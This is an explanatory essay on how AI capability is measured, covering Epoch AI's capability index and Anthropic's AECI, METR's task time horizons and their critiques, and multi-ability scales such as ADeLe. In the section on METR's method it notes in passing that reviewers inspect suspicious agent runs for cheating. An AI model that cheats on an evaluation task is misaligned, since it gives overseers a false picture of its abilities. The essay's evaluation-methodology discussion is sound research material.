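In April 2026 Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks). The company started from Epoch AI's code and combined the public scores with its own results. The data covered about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's data set, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal. Anthropic enters the same model separately for different settings, such as with and without chain-of-thought reasoning.

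AECI scores differ from public ones because they use a different mix of tests. The two halves of the data are also only weakly linked, because few models and tests appear in both. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing the two indexes directly. But AECI values from Kaplan's article, which IT之家 reported, show how far apart the indexes are for some older models. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024.

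| Model | AECI | Public ECI | 90% interval for public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | Fixed |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

No model's scores differ by more than two points, and only o3's AECI falls outside the public interval. This agreement is encouraging, though the two indexes share some of their data. It is also weak evidence about Anthropic's newest models, whose scores depend more on private tests.

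Anthropic has too few hard tests for models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Most of its benchmarks were below that model's level, so the model's AECI has a wide margin of error. Anthropic calculated the margin by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic used the tests it was already tracking, which avoids picking them to suit the result, but the selection still reflects what the company had found worth tracking.

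A model can also be more useful than its AECI suggests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes an internal model that Anthropic found noticeably better for its own work than Mythos 5, although the model's AECI was only 1.5 points higher. thezvi guesses that Anthropic hadn't given it a broad set of general skills, because it was meant only for internal use. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low for this reason. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model, and chose one mainly for simplicity.

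### Thin links between tests

If few models connect two groups of tests, a mistake in one score can affect many others. In the earlier example, suppose better prompting had raised the third model's score on the hard test from 18% to 23%. The hard test would then look about 2 points easier, and the new model's lead would shrink from 20 points to 18. Every other model linked to the old ones only through that test would also lose about 2 points of its lead.

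More linking models would help if their errors were unrelated, because the errors would tend to cancel out, but not if all the errors had the same cause. Many of the scores in the Rosetta Stone data come from outside testers who didn't always give models the same prompts and tools. If the testers of a hard benchmark usually provide better tools, the benchmark will look easier than it is, no matter how many models take it.

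Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on particular benchmarks by refitting the scale 100 times with some left out at random. The estimated yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the refits, with a median of 0.54, close to the original 0.55. Requiring less overlap produced similar results overall but more outliers. The estimated overall rate of progress is therefore fairly reliable, but a single model's score can be very uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, has a public ECI of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end would have put it well ahead of GPT-5, which came out a month earlier.

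The newest benchmarks have the weakest links to the rest of the scale, since few models do well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard they are. The estimates should improve as stronger models take the tests, but developers want to know how capable those models are when they first appear.

The ECI can also overcount similar benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering them separately would roughly double the weight of its questions without adding any information. Item response theory avoids this when it has results for each question, but the ECI uses whole-benchmark scores. The paper's collection probably also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that improves mainly in those subjects will gain more points than one that improves in a subject such as writing.

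### Scores that developers choose to publish

Developers can publish their best results and leave out the rest. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. Independent testing is less effective against developers tuning a model for a well-known test, because an independent tester will record the inflated score too.

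Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such tuning. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had published a score on it, then compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. When they divided the benchmarks at random instead, they often found gaps that large (the average p-value was 0.22).

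The result makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. Nineteen benchmarks is a small sample, and publishing a score is a crude sign of tuning, because developers may report tests they didn't train for and leave out some that they did.

Uneven tuning matters most when comparing developers. If every developer tuned equally hard for one benchmark, the method would mostly treat that benchmark as easier. If only some did, their models would look too capable compared with the others. Epoch AI suspects that this makes open-weight models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

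### Why old models are measured worst

The public index starts in 2023, mostly because earlier models have few scores. Even among the models it includes, older ones have much wider intervals. GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide and LLaMA-7B's is nearly 18, compared with about six for the best models of 2026.

Ho and colleagues tried extending their scale to older models. The jump from an early version of GPT-3 to GPT-4 came out at about 0.6 units, and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit. Many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have hidden how much had changed. They also warn that the earliest scores are especially unreliable, so I don't think this comparison should overturn people's impressions.

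Epoch AI has added older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. Developers reported the scores on these themselves, so selective reporting affects the index more in the years with the least data. Rerunning the old models would be better where they are still available.

### Does the shape of the curve matter?

The formula gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, with only its position and slope varying. A real benchmark might have many easy questions, a few very hard ones and nothing in between. Scores on it would rise quickly, level off and then rise again once models could solve the hard questions, and no logistic curve fits that pattern.

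As a check, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions performed about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%, so the method's predictions don't depend much on the exact shape of the curve.

The estimated size of a gain can depend on whether benchmark scores are assumed to rise with capability in a straight line or an S-curve. With a straight line, going from 90% to 98% on a benchmark takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 58%, but with an S-curve it takes more than five times as much. The data barely favour either shape, so Epoch AI's aim of making 10 points mean the same everywhere on the scale rests partly on an assumption about the shape.

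For most of the scale, harder benchmarks reduce the error from assuming the wrong shape for the curve that relates capability to score. A model that moves from 90% to 98% on one benchmark may move from 40% to 60% on a harder one, where a straight line and an S-curve nearly agree. Few harder benchmarks exist for the best models, so the assumed shape matters most for them.

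## The case for measuring the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. Unlike an ECI score, it is expressed in a familiar unit, time.

Human working time also keeps its meaning as AI changes. Its units are already defined, whereas Epoch AI chose two models to set the size of the ECI's unit. The tasks in METR's original collection take a person from about one second to about 30 hours, a ratio of roughly 100,000 to 1, so GPT-2 and modern AI agents fit on the same graph. The time horizon also includes the gains from post-training, because METR tests finished models with tools.

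### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, Nathan Witkin counts 170 tasks in the original collection: 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a set called HCAST that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours.

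METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. One very slow person affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

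METR next turns the model into an AI agent by connecting it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. METR adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each main task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and σ is the logistic function that the ECI also uses. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%.

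Unlike the ECI, this formula bases a task's difficulty on how long people needed to complete it, so errors in those times directly affect the results.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, which is roughly the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so β × log₂(h / t) is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which the logistic function converts to a 77% chance of success.

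| Human time | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

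The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model may always succeed on some and always fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, when its horizon was estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run on the rest.

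A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

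### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the full paper on the method, covered 12 leading models released since 2019. Their time horizons had doubled about every seven months, which is about a 3.3-fold increase each year.

Growth this fast makes some forecasts less sensitive to measurement errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reached a given level would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. Such a forecast could still go wrong in many ways, but the exact length of the horizons matters less than whether they keep growing at the same rate.

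In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. They show how far horizons had risen since GPT-4. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and its current figures differ somewhat.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
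| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes–3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |

Growth had also sped up. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, or about sevenfold and 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow so quickly from a small base.

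In these rates, every doubling counts as an equal step, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. There were few tasks left that the best model usually failed.

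### The November 2026 update

METR responded by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the second half of the title, they warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They model a second measure, the MCI, in addition to the time horizon.

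The exponential growth has continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse when success depended on judgement. In one task they designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did so less well than humans.

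Training methods could explain much of this gap. A program can run and score a piece of code within seconds, so reinforcement learning can use a huge number of attempts. Nobody can score a new research direction that quickly, because its value may take months to appear and experts may still disagree about it.

Models are still improving at these tasks. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The staff found none of the designs useful, so a design could presumably meet the bar without being useful. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

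METR had already begun to rely on other kinds of test. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 in September, before the model's release, using five tasks that included a set of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR has used the same contest for its expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which people and AI agents get equal improvement for their money.

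### Are the tasks too tidy?

Witkin thinks METR's tasks differ from real work in several ways, including their automatic checking. He takes most of his list from METR's own paper. The tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and the environment changes only when the agent acts. By contrast, when a programmer repairs a live service, customers keep using it, colleagues keep changing the code, and a bad command can permanently delete data.

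METR scored its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. In the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline finding. The figure doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length. If the messier tasks also took people longer, models would have done worse on them anyway. The figure also describes models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models do.

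METR largely accepts the objection. It describes its tasks as cleaner than paid work and reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day. The time horizon is therefore best read as a measure of performance on well-specified technical work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, so even a reliable figure for programming can't be applied to law or management.

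Witkin also suspects that models saw some of the answers during training. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST set have public solutions, and he estimates a similar share for the part METR used. METR (2026) checked how much its public tasks, about 15% of the newer collection, affected the results. Removing them barely changed most models' 50% horizons, but cut that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR attributes that drop to the model's high scores on the public AI research tasks, and those scores seemed legitimate. The check is reassuring for most models, but it can't rule out contamination, because solutions to some private tasks may also be online.

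### How good is the human clock?

Witkin's most serious charge is that METR timed too few people per task, all from one social circle, to represent software engineers in general. For the original study, METR had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. It found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks.

METR wants to know how long an expert takes, so the people it times don't need to represent all programmers. But the measure needs a consistent standard across tasks, which is hard to get from three attempts at each. A task might count as three hours long because of who happened to try it.

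Witkin also objects that METR paid its testers by the hour, so slow work earned them more. But they also received bonuses. By his account, finishing successfully earned half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and being the fastest earned the full rate times that average. At $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, the fastest person would get an extra $320. Someone who lost that bonus by working slowly would have to waste four hours to earn it back, but someone with no hope of being fastest could gain $80 from every wasted hour. The pay scheme could therefore have lengthened some times, but it also rewarded speed.

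METR itself says its times are probably too long for another reason. Its testers start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, while a professional usually knows it already, so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a newcomer.

METR's usual calculation treats each human time as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The confidence intervals of the horizons became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

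Individual horizons were much less certain. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. A reported horizon of four hours could then be anything from 1 hour 44 minutes to 9 hours 12 minutes.

If METR's testers were slow, every model's time horizon would be overstated by the same factor, so the doubling time wouldn't change. Suppose three models released four months apart have measured horizons of one, two and four hours. If the true figures are 2.3 times smaller, the horizons become 26, 52 and 104 minutes, which still double every four months. The correction changes only the dates when AI reaches a given level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach each level about four months later.

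Counting people's failed attempts, by contrast, raises the estimated horizons. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who worked for hours and gave up. Those people would probably have needed longer than the ones who finished, so this method makes hard tasks look too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

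An error that grows with task length would be more damaging, because it would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error of this kind, which we can't check with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and real growth would be faster than METR reports.

The longest tasks could also introduce an error in the opposite direction. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January collection, and used estimates for the rest. Suppose those estimates were twice the true times, so that a model with a reported horizon of 16 hours really had one of eight. The horizon would then have doubled 7.1 times from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, instead of 8.1, and the true doubling time would be about 14% longer than reported. Growth would still be fast, but the familiar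 unit of human working hours would be less useful, since few people had actually worked those hours.

The obvious remedy is to collect more timings, but this quickly gets expensive. At $75 an hour, paying three people to each spend a 160-hour working month on one task would cost $36,000 before bonuses, and some of them would probably fail.

### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, responded to the excitement over Mythos Preview's 16-hour result. He regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI, and thinks a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address it. He also denies that Mythos has "broken" the graph. He says METR may have run out of tasks for finding the 50% point, but there is plenty of room left at 80%, and more at 95%.

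How much 50% is worth depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, checking the agent's work takes c hours, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent has failed. The person then spends, on average:

c + (1 − p) × t

The agent saves time only if c, the time a person spends checking its work, is less than p × t, where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the person would take to do the task. With a four-hour task and a 50% chance of success, a half-hour check brings the person's average time down to 2.5 hours, including the time spent redoing failed tasks. If checking takes two hours, the agent saves no time. Where nobody checks the work, as when an agent changes a live system by itself, failing half the time would be unacceptable.

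METR replies that it can't measure very high reliability well. In the worked example, the agent with a four-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds. METR would need many more tasks of that length and accurate human times for them. A single faulty task could also badly distort the result, because one false failure in a hundred would use up all the failures that 99% reliability allows.

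METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown about equally fast, so it expects the same at higher success rates. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, the two horizons aren't fully independent, since a single curve with two adjustable numbers produces both. If the curve's slope stays the same, the 80% horizon has to grow exactly as fast as the 50% one. An agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent improves on very long tasks, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes.

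Estimates of the 80% horizon also disagree widely. In its March check, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis, concludes instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are as hard for the agent as typical eight-hour tasks, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks of seven or eight minutes. The agent in the worked example would succeed on 35% of the first group and 95% of the second, for an average of 65% instead of 77%. METR's curve already reflects some of this variation because METR fits it to real successes and failures, but the dispute leaves the 80% figures much less certain than the 50% ones.

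People aren't perfectly reliable either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's success rate at each task length with that of METR's own human testers, instead of with a fixed 50% or 80%. If skilled people fail many of the longest tasks, an agent that succeeds half the time may be closer to human performance than it appears. METR has given these human success rates little weight because its testers had weak incentives to persevere with long tasks.

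### What happens on real work

OpenAI's internal records allow a rough test of the time horizon on tasks outside METR's collection. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks on their own, grouped by the company's estimate of how long a person would need. The last two columns of the table come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates, placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its time range.

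| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's tasks but faster than the original seven-month doubling time. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Two success rates per month are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures rely on extrapolating that curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

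Still, the October figure agrees with a separate estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Agents seem to succeed at more of the long tasks while still often failing at short ones, as we would expect from Marcus's complaint about reliability.

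Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's graph are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Part of that gap arises because the forecasts convert recent ECI scores into time horizons that METR has not measured. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, taken from METR's own graph, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Differences in how quickly the humans used for comparison work may account for much of the remaining gap. Naam notes that a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would reduce four hours to 24 minutes. If OpenAI's time estimates are based on how long its own researchers would take, the two results are fairly close.

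The difference in growth rates is harder to explain this way, because a fixed advantage for insiders wouldn't change the doubling time. The difference may arise because researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve. In October, someone might give an agent a two-hour task that they wouldn't have trusted it with in March, in which case OpenAI's success rates would understate the improvement.

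## The case for several scores instead of one

We can learn little about a model's legal work from its time horizon on programming tasks, and any single measure of capability has a similar problem. When the score rises, the model may have improved at everything or only in mathematics. Some researchers would therefore replace the single score with separate scores for different abilities.

### Equal averages, opposite profiles

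Suppose last year's model scores 60% in both mathematics and office work, and its developer releases two successors. Model A scores 80% in mathematics and 50% in office work, and model B does the reverse.

| Model | Mathematics | Office work | Average, one test of each | Average, three mathematics tests and one office test | Average, one mathematics test and three office tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
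| Last year's | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 65% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

With one mathematics test and one office test, the successors look equally good. With three mathematics tests, A appears to have gained 12.5 points and B to have become worse, and with three office tests the results are reversed. The choice of tests therefore determines which model appears to have improved. The ECI probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which has a similar effect.

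Real models can differ in this way. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same 16,108 questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 68% right. A DeepSeek model about one twenty-ninth its size, which had learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger model, got 70%. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and mathematics even in small models. The two models therefore probably reached similar totals through different strengths, Llama through knowledge and the DeepSeek model through reasoning.

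### General capability and "Claudiness"

The statistical evidence for separate abilities is weaker than these examples suggest, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then looks for further sums, uncorrelated with the ones already found, that account for what is left. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

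share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If four benchmarks all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the largest principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in their standardized scores. If they are uncorrelated, it explains 25%, the same as any one benchmark. Researchers call the largest component a general factor when every benchmark has a positive weight in it.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the ECI. The general factor accounted for about half the variation. Only one other component exceeded what random data would produce, and only barely. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It was nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models, while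 the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models, which could have distorted such a faint pattern.

A large general factor could mean that models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves them at very different tasks. Or the abilities could be separate, with developers paying to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent", and notes that benchmark scores would look much the same either way. It takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

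If the contingent view is right, benchmarks will correlate less when a developer specialises, and a single index will understate the gains that developer cares about most. Anthropic's internal model, which was noticeably more useful to the company than expected from its AECI, may be an early example of this.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size, since larger models tend to do better on everything. Kearns estimates the effect of size separately from models' abilities. On results from a leaderboard of open models, this method fits better than ordinary factor analysis and predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws. Separating out size helps show which abilities differ between models, but it is less useful for tracking progress, because a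 gain from making a model larger is still a gain.

### How many abilities are there?

The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' method, points out that studies have found one, two or three abilities in the scores of language models. It attributes the disagreement partly to narrow collections of benchmarks and partly to changes in the models studied. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. If they all write grammatical English, grammar won't appear as a factor, and neither will an ability that they all lack. The number of factors can therefore change when researchers add newer models to the sample.

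*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that a single general factor may explain less of the variation in models' benchmark scores than it once did. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models from after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it accounted for 64%. A second factor seemed to separate hard reasoning from broad recall. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

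A much larger sample points towards a single ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer puts the usual share in tests of people at 40–60%. But the 2026 paper also treats its result as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing.

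Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale to adjust AI prices for quality, and concluded that the data don't determine the number of abilities. One test is to fit a single scale and check whether the remaining errors on different benchmarks are correlated. The data included 4,605 scores from 782 models, but too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks for this check.

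Zhu found hints of more than one ability. Pairs of the benchmarks that link old and new models usually ranked models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.81, but the weak pairs all involved GSM8K (school math word problems) and older tests of knowledge. On five benchmarks, Zhu could also rank models by their answers to individual questions. These rankings had a median correlation of 0.73 with overall capability, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

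### Four abilities, with people on the same scales

Comparing models with people shows the limits of a single scale more clearly. The ECI's formula gives each model or person one capability number, and the one with the higher number should have the higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

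A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives each model, and each group of people, four abilities:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, a₁ to a₄ are their weights on a particular benchmark, d is the benchmark's difficulty, g is the score from guessing, and σ is the logistic function. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

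The researchers derived four abilities from the fit rather than choosing them in advance, and named each after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Probably above every group, including committees of experts |
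| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because no current model has taken the main tests |

The science tests measure broad recall more than research ability, so the result for science is less impressive than it sounds. On one chemistry test, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. If recent trends continue, the best models will overtake committees of experts in agentic work by mid-2027, but in fluid intelligence they will only match individual experts around spring 2027 and top performers in 2028.

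The four-ability version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale does, and the margin is about 30 times its standard error. But the data include people and the puzzles they find easy, and a single scale fits these badly, so the advantage may be smaller among AI models alone.

The choice of four abilities is much less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and repeated fits at first found different sets of abilities. To get a stable set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, and in those four the best models still scored lower than average people in fluid intelligence.

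The assumption about new releases could itself produce part of the measured gain. The data can outweigh it, but recent models often have few scores. Epoch AI's own index avoids this problem because it ignores release dates.

### Rating the task instead of comparing the models

Zhou and colleagues choose the abilities in advance rather than inferring them from the scores. Their method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), starts by rating what each question demands.

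The ratings use 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two account for how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three example questions at each level. A question about where a girl will look for her marble after someone moved it while she was away might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

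GPT-4o applied the scales to all 16,108 questions, producing about 290,000 ratings. On a sample that five people had also rated, its average agreement with their consensus was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's level of natural-science knowledge, for example, using only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level of demand for that knowledge, then fit an S-curve to the results. The model's level is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

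For Llama 3.1 405B, that point is 4.3. The model got 62% of the selected questions right, but this percentage depends on the mix of questions. If the testers repeated the level-5 questions hundreds of times, the percentage would fall below 40%, while the success rate at each level and the 4.3 would stay the same.

ADeLe calculates a model's level without using other models' results, so a level of 4.3 stays at 4.3 however good next year's models are. This is valuable in a long series. By contrast, when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks to the ECI, it has to estimate the scale again, and the scores of old models can change. ADeLe levels do depend on the rater, though, so replacing GPT-4o with a stricter model could shift all of them.

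Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile with an example involving four abilities. A model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average level, 2.25, is well above the task's average demand of 1.25, so someone comparing only the averages would expect the model to succeed. Comparing the abilities one by one predicts failure, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2.

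The ratings also help predict results on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's ratings. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance 88% of the time. This figure comes from new questions in familiar tasks, though Microsoft's *ADeLe* appears to describe it as about 88% accuracy on new tasks. On entirely new benchmarks, the average across models was 75%, compared with 69% for a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. Six of the scales worked about as well as the full set, so a useful profile could be much shorter.

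ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but its collection of questions can still saturate. Few questions are at level 5 or above, and the best of the 15 models already succeeded on a good share of those. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales for levels 5 to 10. The method needs both these scales and harder questions before it can measure the best models of late 2026 well.

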